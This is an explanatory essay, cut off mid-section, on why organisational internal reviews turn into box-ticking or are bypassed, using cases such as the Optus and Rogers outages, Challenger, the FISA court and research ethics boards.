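# Why internal review processes become box-ticking or get routed around

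## What is an internal review, and how can one tell whether it works?

An internal review is a check that a team's work must pass before it goes ahead, done by people in the same organisation but outside the team. A university holds one before its researchers recruit human subjects, and a frontier AI lab (a company that builds the most capable AI models) holds one before it releases a model. The submitting team, whose work is under review, knows the work best but also has deadlines and a stake in the result, which is the usual reason for having other people review it.

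A review can exist on paper and still fail to stop what it was meant to stop. On 18 September 2025, engineers at Nokia, a contractor to the Australian telephone company Optus, began a routine firewall upgrade by locking a gateway without first diverting its traffic. Ordinary calls went through by another path, but over almost 14 hours, 455 of 605 calls to 000, the emergency number, failed, by the count of the newswire AAP. *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade* (Manekar and Lahiri, 2025) reports that two people died.

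The written procedure for the job lacked the diversion step. Nokia had picked a version from 2022, although engineers had used a newer one at the same exchange weeks earlier. Three peer reviewers read the procedure and approved it. Nokia also rated the change "no impact". According to an account published by TelSoc, the Australian telecommunications society, the work therefore skipped a deeper engineering review and never went before the senior board that examines risky changes.

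Kerry Schott, who led the inquiry that Optus commissioned, blamed the outage on carelessness and a lack of discipline in following procedure. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post on the inquiry, objects that the engineer who did the upgrade followed exactly the procedure that colleagues had selected and reviewed. It adds that Schott never explains how three reviewers missed the same gap. The second objection matters more here, because Optus can't tell from a finding of carelessness whether its next three reviewers will do any better.

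### The parts of a review

Every review has a *trigger*, the rule that says which work must be reviewed. The trigger often depends on a rating of the work's risk or size, and the team submitting the work frequently does the rating, as happened at Nokia.

Some reviews also have a *gate*, a technical or legal barrier that stops work from going ahead until the review is recorded as passed. For example, when a proposal for a new European Commission law comes with an impact assessment, an internal board must give the assessment a positive opinion, with or without reservations, before the Commission can put the proposal forward. Without a gate, the review depends on the team choosing to wait.

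An organisation can legitimately proceed despite a reviewer's objection or a rule in two ways. An *exception* is a recorded permission to go ahead without meeting a requirement. An *override* is a decision by someone senior to go ahead against the reviewers' advice. Most organisations need both, since rules fit some cases badly and reviewers can be wrong. Keeping a record makes them tolerable, because someone can later count the exceptions, read the reasons and ask who signed.

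### Two ways to fail

*Box-ticking* is a review that produces the required records but rarely finds or changes anything that matters. *Evasion* is getting work through without the review it should have had, by skipping the review, relabelling or splitting the work, or using an exempt path. Optus had something of each on the same night, when three reviewers passed a faulty procedure and a wrong rating kept the change away from people who might have caught the fault.

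Evasion here means that work bypassed its review, whether or not anyone intended it to. The Canadian operator Rogers provides an unintentional example. In July 2022, more than 12 million Rogers customers lost service after staff deleted a filter from some routers and a flood of routing data crashed the core of the network within minutes. The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a study for the Canadian regulator, reports that Rogers first rated the upgrade "High" risk. The company's risk algorithm counted earlier successes in a change's favour, and after several clean phases it rated the sixth "Low". Staff therefore did not have to seek higher approval or test the change in a laboratory. But the earlier phases had involved different work, and by industry norms a change to that kind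 of filter is high-risk regardless of what came before.

A label, like a rating, can determine whether a proposal is reviewed. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals* concerns three sets of draft laws, on corporate sustainability, farming and migrant smuggling. Complainants said the Commission had cited urgency to put the proposals forward without impact assessments. The Commission's internal review applies only to proposals that come with an assessment, so a proposal without one skips it. Urgency can justify an exception. According to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making*, the faults the Ombudsman found included that the Commission had not sufficiently justified the urgency to the public and had not documented its departures from its own rules. Without that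 documentation, even people acting in good faith will find it hard to tell a legitimate exception from evasion.

Box-ticking and evasion are worth distinguishing because fixing one can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. Better reviewers don't help with work that never reaches them, and requiring review in more cases sends more work to reviewers who may already be skimming. Box-ticking leaves approvals on file, but evasion may leave no record, so an auditor who reads only the review's own records will miss it.

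### Where the evidence comes from

Reviews at AI labs are recent and few, so most of what anyone knows about internal review comes from three older fields.

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human subjects in the United States. These boards have worked under federal rules for decades, long enough for researchers and government auditors to study how they decide and how investigators get around them.

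Security and privacy reviewers inside companies look for ways a new product could expose the company's systems or its users' data. Much of the public evidence about their reviews comes from regulators and lawsuits, so it overrepresents reviews that went wrong.

A change advisory board (CAB) is a committee outside the development team that approves changes to live software systems. Software teams make many changes, and failures often show up within hours, so it is easier to check whether approval is associated with better results in software than in the other two fields.

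### Why the approval rate proves little

The easiest figure for an organisation to produce about a review is its approval rate, the share of submissions it lets through. Britain's financial regulator found change boards with approval rates above 90%. A high rate does not show that a review is a rubber stamp, though critics tend to treat it as proof.

In an invented example, two boards each receive 1,000 submissions, of which 50 are harmful. Board A refuses 80% of the harmful ones (40) and wrongly refuses 2% of the other 950 (19), for a total of 59. Board B also refuses 59, but picks them at random. Since 5% of submissions are harmful, about 3 of those 59 will be harmful.

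| Illustration | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions refused | 59 | 59 |
| Approval rate | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Harmful submissions caught | 40 | about 3 |
| Harmful submissions approved | 10 | about 47 |
| Harmless submissions refused | 19 | about 56 |

Nobody could tell these two boards apart by their approval rates. Both rates are high mainly because most submissions are harmless, and any board that usually judges harmless work correctly will approve nearly everything.

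The approval rate also depends on when the counting starts. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on US government requests for surveillance, is not an internal review because it sits outside the agencies that apply to it, but its results are reported in two ways. The US Department of Justice (2026) reported that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance and modified the orders in eight. But government lawyers normally send the court a proposed application at least a week before they want a ruling, and they may rewrite or drop it after hearing from the judge's staff. Counted from that earlier stage, there were 257 applications (this count also includes requests for physical searches alone). The court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 outright. By this count, 39% of requests were changed or refused,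 compared with a 100% approval rate for final applications.

Something similar may explain the figures from the Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks British government departments' assessments of new regulation. Its *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) reports that 95% were fit for purpose, with 6 of 122 failing. These ratings were given after the committee's scrutiny, so a draft that a department repaired along the way counts the same as one that was sound from the start.

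### Deterrence before submission

A review can also reduce harm before teams submit anything, because teams that expect close scrutiny may fix a plan first or drop it. In the illustration, suppose that teams facing Board A fix 40 of their 50 harmful plans before submitting them. The board, which is as accurate as before, now catches 8 of the remaining 10 and wrongly stops about 20 harmless ones. Its approval rate *rises* to about 97%, and the number of harmful submissions it approves falls from 10 to 2.

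The deterrent effect of a review is hard to observe, since it means counting things people decided not to do. The best evidence comes from merger control, where governments rather than colleagues review the plans. The UK government's *The deterrent effect of competition authorities’ work* (2017), a survey of the research, cites questionnaire studies in which firms abandoned around 4–18% of potential mergers because of merger control and restructured another 2–15%. It also warns that a competition authority with few cases may be bad at finding offences, or so good at deterring them that few remain.

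A change in American law allowed a better test than questionnaires. In 2001 the United States raised the size at which firms must notify the government of a merger from $10 million to $50 million in the target's assets, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019). Deals between those sizes immediately became exempt. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared mergers between competitors, which the authorities might have opposed, with other mergers of the same size. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply while the others did not. He attributes almost all of the rise to firms responding to the lighter scrutiny.

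So the old threshold had been deterring deals that no investigator ever saw, though those deals were not necessarily bad. Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) points out that Wollmann admitted he lacked the data to show that the extra mergers harmed competition. Deterrence can keep people from proposing sound work as well as harmful work, and an internal review that scares teams away from good projects will produce the same statistics as one that prompts them to fix bad ones.

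### Better measures

The most direct measure is a *seeded test*, in which someone puts a known fault or fake submission into a review to see whether the reviewers catch it. US government investigators once tested research ethics boards this way with a made-up study protocol. In the illustration, Board A would catch about 16 of 20 seeded faults and Board B about one. But reviewers may catch a crude seeded fault and still miss the subtler errors that real teams make, and if they expect the test, it measures their best behaviour.

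Another measure is the number of changes made because of review. The surveillance court offers a usable model because the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts defines what counts. Shortening an authorisation, adding a reporting duty or redrawing a target counts as a modification. If the government withdraws a request after learning that the judge would refuse it, that counts as a denial. But the count omits cases where the court's questions lead the government to add facts to an application without changing the proposed order. The definitions also leave some room for discretion. When the court's presiding judge first gave Congress such a figure, 24.4% of matters over three months, he conceded that whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, could be "a judgment call" (Walton, 2013). An internal review that reports its changes faces the same difficulty,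 and its reviewers have a stronger temptation to inflate the count, since they can always ask for another paragraph. The count is therefore of little use unless someone separates changes to the work itself from changes to the paperwork.

Later incidents among approved work are the closest measure of whether a review does its job. In the illustration, Board A's approvals contain 10 harmful items and Board B's about 47, and the difference should show over time. If submissions are few or disasters rare, that may take many years, and a clean record in the meantime can lead to the same mistake as the Rogers algorithm. Organisations can learn sooner by rechecking a sample of approved work. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General did this with 29 surveillance applications that the court had approved. The FBI's rules require a file of documents supporting the factual statements in each application,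 and the auditors found breaches of those rules in all 29. The Justice Department then reported 209 errors to the court, four of which it considered material. In more than 200 other instances, the file lacked adequate support for a statement, though officials later found the support elsewhere. Across more than 7,000 applications, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General counted 183 with the file missing in whole or part. A judge can question the facts in an application but will not easily notice that the supporting file is incomplete. The recheck also distinguished a widespread failure of record-keeping from a much rarer failure of substance, which no approval rate could have done.

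All of these measures cover only work that somebody submitted. To detect evasion, an organisation has to measure the share of eligible work that was submitted at all. As Wollmann writes in *How to Get Away with Merger*, a later study of American dialysis clinics, "governments can't block what they don't see." The review's own files don't show what was never submitted, so the organisation needs an independent list of what went ahead, such as a log of software releases or a register of funded studies, to compare with the list of what the reviewers saw. It also has to judge eligibility by the risk of the work, regardless of the rating the team gave it. Otherwise, a change like the one at Rogers counts as properly exempt.

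## Why do teams avoid review, and why do reviewers stop looking hard?

Going through a review takes time and effort, and people put up with only so much of either. An influential account of that limit comes from computer security, where employees face small demands all day, such as changing a password or encrypting a file. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't comply with security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits of complying, both for themselves and, as they saw it, for the company. The researchers used these interviews to develop the idea that each person has a *compliance budget*, a limited amount of effort they will tolerate for the sake of security, and stops complying once the demands have used it up.

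*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on this research, lists two features of the budget that matter for internal review. Perceived burden influences people more than measurable burden, and the load adds up across tasks. A team may therefore skip a review that takes only an hour because its members have already spent the week on access requests and training modules. The people who run the review won't see those other demands, and may conclude that the team is lazy or hostile.

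The budget is a way of organising what people said in interviews. Interviews with 17 employees can show which reasons people give, but not how much effort they will tolerate or whether compliance drops suddenly at some point. A direct test would remove one demand and see whether people then complied more with the others. If they didn't, people would seem to judge each demand separately by the effort it takes, which would be evidence against a shared budget. Blythe, Coventry and Little, who interviewed 20 employees at two organisations, also object to research that treats compliance as a single behaviour. Someone may always lock their screen when they leave their desk and still ignore the rule on sharing files.

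### When evasion pays

For a single decision, a simple sum shows what a team has to gain from evasion. Going through review costs the team the delay (D), plus the chance of refusal (q) times what it would lose if the reviewers refused (R). Evading costs it the chance that someone notices (p) times the penalty (P). If the team cares about nothing else, evasion pays when

D + qR > pP

In a hypothetical product launch where each day of delay costs $200,000, a ten-day review costs $2 million. This example ignores, for now, the chance that reviewers refuse the launch. If the team expects a 5% chance of being caught avoiding review and a $10 million penalty if caught, avoiding it has an expected cost of $0.5 million, a quarter of the cost of waiting. At a 30% chance, the expected penalty is $3 million, and the team does better to submit. The two costs are equal at 20%.

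| Invented launch | Cost of going through review | Expected penalty for evading | Cheaper for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day review, 5% detection | $2 million | $0.5 million | Evade |
| Ten-day review, 30% detection | $2 million | $3 million | Submit |
| The same, with a 10% chance of losing a $15 million project | $3.5 million | $3 million | Evade |
| Two-day review, 5% detection | $0.4 million | $0.5 million | Submit |

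The possibility of refusal matters most for the work that most needs review. A team with a plainly safe plan expects approval and loses only the ten days. A team that sees a 10% chance of losing a $15 million project faces an additional expected loss of $1.5 million, which makes evasion cheaper again even with a 30% chance of being caught. So if teams can judge their own risk, the ones that evade review will tend to have riskier projects than the ones that submit. The review will then see mostly harmless projects, and its approval rate will rise because the riskiest ones are bypassing it.

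Managers who discover evasion often respond with penalties. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, say many organisations still rely on policies that forbid behaviour and punish those who don't comply. In theory, increasing the penalty works as well as increasing the chance of detection. If the chance of detection is 5%, a $40 million penalty would match the cost of the ten-day wait. But a company can dismiss an employee but can't collect $40 million from one, and managers may hesitate to punish a team that has just shipped something profitable.

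A team can also have good reason to avoid a review that its company has good reason to want, because the team misses its deadline now, while the company pays the fine, perhaps years later and after the people responsible have changed jobs. If the team feels the full $2 million cost of delay but only a tenth of the penalty, then even with a 30% chance of detection, its share of the expected penalty is only $0.3 million.

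### What the sum leaves out

Many people submit their work even when they would gain by avoiding review, because they agree with its purpose or don't like deceiving colleagues. The employees in Beautement and colleagues' interviews considered the company's interests as well as their own. Review can also benefit the team directly, when a reviewer finds a fault that would have embarrassed it or shares the blame if something goes wrong later. If reviewers never find anything, the team loses the first of these benefits, which is the better reason to submit.

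Perceived fairness probably matters too. A team that sees favoured colleagues pass without questions may resent even a short wait, and a refusal is easier to accept when it comes with reasons. People who skip the official procedure can still care about risk. In *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2017) found employees who made their own security arrangements instead of either complying with the official ones or ignoring security.

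Some evasion is unintentional. *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (Bentham's Gaze, 2020), an account of research at University College London, describes employees who fall back on rules of thumb, often because they don't know the right thing to do. A rule that requires review for "significant" changes or "sensitive" data can cause the same confusion. Larger penalties won't help much, because an engineer who believes a change has no impact won't expect to be punished for skipping review. They may even make things worse if they discourage people from asking whether the rule applies.

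The right fix depends on why teams avoid review, so the cause is worth finding out first. Faster review or better detection should bring back teams that skip it deliberately, while a clearer rule about when review is required will do more for teams that are confused. Managers can partly tell the two apart by looking at which projects were never submitted. Teams that skip review deliberately are likely to hold back urgent and risky projects, while confused teams are likely to miss some routine ones as well.

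### Why organisations keep reviews that find little

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) proposed a reason why an organisation might keep running a review that catches almost nothing, even if nobody involved is lazy. They argued that many organisations adopt formal structures because outsiders consider them proper, whether or not the structures help with the work. Having the expected offices and committees gives an organisation legitimacy, which brings resources and a better chance of survival. They called the rules behind such structures "myths" because people take their value for granted instead of checking it.

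Rules that satisfy outsiders can fit the work badly, so an organisation might work less well if it followed them to the letter but would lose its standing if it openly dropped them. According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations resolve this by keeping the structure but separating it from what people actually do, which sociologists call *decoupling*. Managers then avoid inspecting too closely, since that would expose the gap, and trust that everyone is acting in good faith. In internal review, the committee meets and keeps minutes while the teams carry on much as they would have without it.

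Meyer and Rowan offered a theory for others to test. Talking About Organizations' *Institutionalized Rules and Formal Structures*, the notes to a podcast on their article, lists the research they proposed, including whether organisations that adopt more of the expected rules are more likely to survive. For internal review, the timing of adoption would be good evidence. The theory predicts that companies will set up a review when regulators or rivals expect one, and keep it whatever it finds. The theory would look weak if companies mostly set up reviews after their own accidents and repaired or abolished the ones that caught nothing. If a review began as a gesture to outsiders but regularly changed the work, that would support the theory's explanation of why reviews are set up, but count against its claim that they are kept separate from the work.

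In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power argues that audits struggle to supply the assurance people now expect of them. He describes an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, which he attributes to political demands for accountability, as auditors moved from company accounts into medicine, technology, the environment and teaching. Auditors can check that a hospital has a system for reviewing its surgery and that the system leaves records, but they can't repeat the operations to see whether the surgeons did them well. Power's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, refers to checks of this kind, which reassure outsiders without establishing much about the work itself.

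In Meyer and Rowan's account, the formal structure has little effect on the work. Power also worries about audits that do affect the work, because people start to favour whatever leaves a record. A team might then spend the last week before a launch completing the risk register instead of running another test, and its review file would look better.

Maltby opens a critique of Power, *There is no such thing as audit society*, by granting that the phrase "audit society" caught on widely. Its popularity doesn't show that most checks are rituals. That idea is hard to refute from an organisation's own files, because an effective check and an empty one can both be expected to produce a clean audit. It would count against the idea if reviewers reliably caught planted faults, or if organisations did measurably better than similar ones after audits began. The American merger rules already count against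 applying the idea everywhere, since the duty to notify deterred real deals.

### Too many cases and too little distance

Reviewers who sincerely want to find faults can still drift into skimming, and a growing caseload gives them a strong reason to. In the simplest model of a queue, cases of varying length arrive at random and a single panel takes them one at a time. The average time from submission to decision, in weeks, is then

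1 / (cases the panel can finish per week − cases that arrive per week)

If a panel can finish 20 cases a week and receives 16, teams wait a quarter of a week for a review on average. If arrivals rise by 19%, to 19 a week, the average wait quadruples to a full week. The panel can bring it back to a quarter of a week by finishing 23 cases a week, which means spending only 13% less time on each. Submitting teams will notice the shorter wait immediately, but anything the panel overlooks as a result will come to light later, if ever. The panel will therefore be tempted to do the same the next time its caseload rises.

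Reviewers also depend on the people they review. The submitting team describes the work, chooses which tests to run and answers questions that nobody else can. A reviewer who doubts an answer usually has to ask the same team for evidence. The reviewer will probably have to work with that team again, and a senior manager who wants the launch may have a say in the reviewer's promotion. A reviewer who stops a launch will face complaints the same day, but if a fault gets through, it may be hard to tell who should have caught it.

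More distance between reviewers and the team would reduce the social pressure, but reviewers who know little about the work can check little more than whether a document is complete. Those who know the work well enough to find a subtle fault have often learned to see it as the team does. The engineers and managers who assessed the space shuttle's booster rockets, for example, knew them very well.

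### How damage became acceptable before Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, and its crew of seven died. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas had escaped through it. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged these rings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why they had kept flying.

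Vaughan found that NASA came to accept the O-ring damage gradually, not through a single decision to ignore the danger. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, she explains that when the damage first appeared, engineers ran tests and thought they understood what had happened. The next several launches went well before the damage came back. Each time, a second O-ring held the gas in. NASA waived its requirements for the rings, which in effect made it acceptable to fly with some erosion. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers also added a heat-resistant putty, and because the shuttle kept returning safely, the repairs seemed to work. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people who repeatedly see a departure from the rules come to find it ordinary, though an outsider would still find it alarming.

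In internal review terms, NASA granted an exception, and each safe flight made it seem more normal. But the safe flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. Challenger's last launch was the 25th of the shuttle programme. If every launch had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 38% chance (0.96 to the power of 24) that the first 24 would all succeed. Twenty-four successes are therefore too few to distinguish a 4% risk from a negligible one. The risk algorithm at Rogers had a similar flaw and relied on far fewer successes.

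Psych Safety's summary of Vaughan's book reports that she found no rules were broken and nobody knowingly gambled with lives. The official commission on the accident and much of the press had concluded instead that managers under schedule and budget pressure knowingly overrode the engineers. If they were right, the managers made the kind of calculation described in the cost condition, and heavier penalties might have changed their decision. But the threat of punishment would not have deterred people who believed they were acting properly.

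Before the launch, the engineers warned about the cold weather, but they lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers that flying was unsafe. This standard was demanding because the engineers had to prove danger, when the other side could have been asked to prove safety. After 24 safe flights, this standard may have seemed reasonable to everyone present.

One case, studied because it ended in disaster, cannot show how often normalisation leads to harm. Organisations often tolerate small departures from their rules, many of them sensible, and few sociologists write books about those that cause no harm. Vaughan adds a second case, though from the same agency, in a later preface, where she argues that a similar decision-making process brought down the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

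### Why rare faults are easy to miss

NASA's engineers had seen the warning sign many times and grown used to it. In most reviews, the opposite problem is more common: reviewers see long runs of submissions with nothing seriously wrong. Experiments on visual search suggest that this alone can make people miss things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search images somewhat like those at an airport baggage check. Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* reports that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people give up each search sooner after many correct answers of "nothing there".

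Fleck and Mitroff suspected that searchers often noticed the target, but only after pressing the key for "absent". They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among up to 18 objects, 1,400 times each, and gave half of them a key for correcting their previous answer. People without that key missed far more tools when tools were rare than when they were common. For people with it, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. If the effect came only from hasty key presses, we could learn little from it about internal review, because reviewers don't approve long risk assessments by accidentally pressing a key.

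In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. They did this over nine months, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in ordinary work, but seven of those 15 were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

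| Who searched | Miss rate when half of cases had a target | Miss rate when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment | 7% | 30% (1% of cases) |
| Volunteers without a correction key (Fleck and Mitroff) | 10% | 31% (2% of cases) |
| Volunteers with a correction key (Fleck and Mitroff) | 4% | 10% (2% of cases) |
| Radiologists (Evans and colleagues) | 12% | 30% (about 1% of cases) |

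The comparison between the clinic and the laboratory is imperfect because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues reply that people should, if anything, try harder when they believe a real patient is involved. Other medical experiments have produced conflicting results. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

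Very rare faults may be an even greater problem. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the same holds for documents, reviewers could be good at catching common faults and still miss a rare one that causes a disaster.

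*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to examine why people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. People demanded much stronger evidence before reporting a rare target, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets apart from everything else did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller.

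Demanding stronger evidence before objecting is often sensible. Suppose a reviewer faces 1,000 submissions, 10 of them harmful, and harmful work looks, on average, two standard deviations more suspicious than harmless work. If the reviewer's threshold for objecting is halfway between the two averages, the reviewer catches about 8 harmful submissions and wrongly objects to 157 harmless ones. If the threshold is half a standard deviation higher, the reviewer catches about 7 and wrongly objects to 66. The higher threshold leads to roughly 90 fewer mistakes overall, which colleagues will welcome, but it also lets through one or two more harmful submissions, which could be a terrible tradeoff for a review meant to prevent disasters.

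Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the opposite effect in a task much more like a review. Participants played members of an institutional review board and judged 240 research proposals ranging from very ethical to very unethical. Partway through, the researchers made unethical proposals rarer for some participants. Those participants began to reject ambiguous proposals that they would have let through earlier, while the others' standards did not change.

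Feedback seems to explain much of the conflict. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether dots were blue while the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. People who were told after each answer whether they were right became more reluctant to call a dot blue, while people who got no feedback became more willing. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) found much the same pattern when people searched for a letter. They missed more of the rare targets with feedback and raised more false alarms without it.

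Internal reviewers rarely find out whether they were right, since a harmful project may take years to go wrong. The feedback they do get is lopsided, because a team with harmless work will complain if they hold it up, but nobody complains about a harmful project that got through. Hearing mainly about false alarms might well make reviewers more lenient, although the feedback experiments alone would suggest that they become stricter as bad submissions grow rare. None of these experiments reproduced feedback dominated by false alarms, but Caruso and colleagues describe one in which feedback that exaggerated misses made people more likely to call a mammogram abnormal, so one-sided feedback can evidently shift people's standards. Seeded tests could give reviewers feedback on their misses, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a laboratory version that reduced that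 effect.

### How each side makes the other worse

Teams' reasons for avoiding review and reviewers' reasons for skimming can reinforce each other. In the invented launch, review takes ten days and a team that skips it has a 25% chance of being caught. If we again leave refusal aside, the expected penalty for skipping is $2.5 million and waiting costs $2 million, so teams submit. Then a few teams skip the review anyway, perhaps because they misread the trigger. When managers find out, they add a form and a second signature, and widen the trigger so that nobody can misread it again. The same reviewers now get more cases, each with more paperwork, and the wait grows to 15 days. Waiting now costs $3 million, so skipping review is cheaper for every team, although managers meant to tighten the rules. The chance of detection would have to rise above 30% to make submitting worthwhile again.

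Meanwhile, reviewers have less time for each case and find less. Teams notice that reviewers ask about missing fields more often than about the design, and they lose respect for the review. The teams that expect trouble have the most to gain by avoiding review, so the work still submitted contains fewer serious faults than before. Reviewers who almost never see a serious fault have little reason to expect one in the next file. If they respond like the participants in Levari and colleagues' experiment, they will object to more harmless work, which adds to the delay and gives teams another reason to avoid review.

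Requiring approval before a project goes ahead can keep teams from skipping the review, but it won't make them respect it. Teams that can't avoid the reviewers will turn to box-ticking instead, learning which answers get through fastest and copying them from the last approved submission.

This loop combines findings from quite different settings, and the evidence for each step is stronger than the evidence that any organisation has gone through the whole loop. Showing that would take several years of records from one organisation on delays, missing submissions and faults caught. The loop also doesn't have to continue once it starts. Managers who measure how long teams wait, as well as how often they evade review, may decide to remove forms instead of adding them. In the invented launch, a two-day review is short enough for teams to submit even when the chance of detection is only 5%.

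## What have research ethics boards shown about evasion and paperwork?

In 1972 Americans learned that the US Public Health Service had left men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease. Two years later Congress required institutions seeking federal health funds for research on people to set up boards that would review the research first. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how these boards work now.

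### How a study gets through

A researcher sends the board a protocol (the written plan of the study) and the consent form that participants will sign. The study's risk determines how closely anyone reviews them.

| Route | Which studies | Who decides | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Listed types, such as anonymous surveys | Someone who knows the rules and is not the researcher | None |
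| Expedited | Certain studies with no more than minimal risk | One experienced board member | Generally none, but yearly for drugs and medical devices |
| Full board | Studies with more than minimal risk | A meeting of most of the board, including a non-scientist | At least yearly |

"Minimal risk" means that harm is no more likely or severe than the harm people face in daily life or a routine medical examination. A board has at least five members. Before approving a study, it must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the likely benefits justify them and that participants will know what they are agreeing to. It can refuse the study or require changes.

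Expedited review saves time on harmless work, but it can also be used to override a board while appearing to consult it. Coast IRB, a for-profit board in Colorado, met three times about a study sponsor's advertisement and finally rejected it as coercive. According to *FDA briefly suspends IRB's ability to do expedited reviews*, Coast's chief executive then appointed a new board member and told him to give the advertisement an expedited review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the man lacked the experience, that the board's chair had not chosen him and that the advertisement did not qualify for expedited review.

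Coast was an independent board, meaning it did not belong to any institution that conducts or sponsors research. Such boards apply the same rules as internal ones, though they aren't strictly internal. The share of experimental drug research they reviewed rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021.

### Eight minutes a study

In 1996 GAO reported that some boards spent only one or two minutes on a study. *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), a report by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the US health department, drew on visits to six large medical centres and information from about 75 boards. At the centres, the number of new studies had risen by an average of 42% in five years, while many boards had no more staff than before. A typical recent meeting had lasted two and a half hours and covered 18 new studies, 9 expedited reviews, 43 amendments and 21 reports of harm or side effects. That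 allowed less than two minutes per item, or about eight minutes per new study if the members had discussed nothing else.

Boards coped by asking one or two members to read each protocol and summarise it for the rest. On some boards, if those members raised no concern, the others discussed the study little or not at all.

The yearly review of studies already under way suffered most. One member said he looked through the summaries during the meeting to see whether a patient had died, and generally asked nothing if none had. Officials at the six centres seldom visited research sites. An earlier inquiry by the same office into trials of four medical devices suggests what they could have missed. It found evasion that review at the start of a study does not prevent. Researchers had implanted one device in three times as many people as the protocol allowed, and one project had continued for six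 weeks after its board suspended it.

The HHS Office of Inspector General stressed that it had not found widespread harm to research subjects. But it did not audit individual decisions, so its evidence shows that boards were hurried but not how many bad studies they approved. The boards didn't know that number either. When inspectors asked officials why they thought their board was effective, the officials almost always cited the lack of serious problems or complaints.

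### What boards discuss

Better evidence comes from researchers who recorded what board members said. Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012), in *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?*, examined 104 reviews by 20 panels at 10 large medical institutions. The panels discussed informed consent in 102 reviews, and questioned it or asked for changes in 92. They discussed risk less consistently. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, which summarises the results, reports that nobody discussed how to reduce the risk in 21% of reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, and that nobody compared the risks with the benefits in half of reviews. A board must settle both points before approving a study.

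A board may not discuss a question in a meeting because the assigned reviewer has already dealt with it or, as *Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out, because the study is straightforward. The second explanation is less convincing for riskier studies. Lidz was impressed by the discussions he heard, which he called thoughtful and serious, but he says in Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* that "they just sometimes don't cover everything."

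Boards may give consent forms so much attention because any member can improve a sentence, whereas judging the danger of an operation takes expertise the board may not have. Lidz suggests that boards could leave the forms to their staff, under a set procedure, and spend the time on safety.

Still, correcting a consent form is not necessarily box-ticking, because an omission can be serious for the people asked to sign it. Between 2004 and 2009, 22 American hospitals and universities took part in a trial that gave premature babies either higher or lower levels of oxygen, all within accepted medical guidelines. More of the babies on lower oxygen died. Federal officials later concluded that the consent form for parents, which the lead university's board had approved, did not describe the foreseeable risks, including the higher risk of death.

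### The gel that did not exist

In 2008 and 2009, GAO tested research ethics boards with a fake study. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators invented a medical-device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a gel for use after surgery on women. The protocol called for pouring about a litre of the gel into the patient's abdomen. It omitted the composition of 97.5% of the gel and falsely stated that the FDA had already cleared it for sale.

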